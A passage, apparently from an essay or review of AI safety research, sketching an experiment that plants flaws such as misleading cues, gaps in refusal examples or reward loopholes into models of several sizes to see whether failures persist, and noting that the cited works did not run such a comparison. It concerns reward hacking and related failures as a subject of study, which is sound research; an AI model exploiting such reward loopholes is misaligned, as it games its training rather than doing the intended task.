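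A direct test of persistence would keep the flaw the same and change only the model. Researchers could plant a misleading cue, a gap in the refusal examples or a loophole in the reward, and train models of several sizes with each flaw. They would need to measure how often each failure occurred and how much harm it did. They would also need baseline models without the flaw, and the same amount of repair work at every size, because developers may put more effort into protecting their most capable models. Neither Branwen nor Dung reports such a comparison, and Hägele and colleagues' main tests did not include a deliberately flawed reward.
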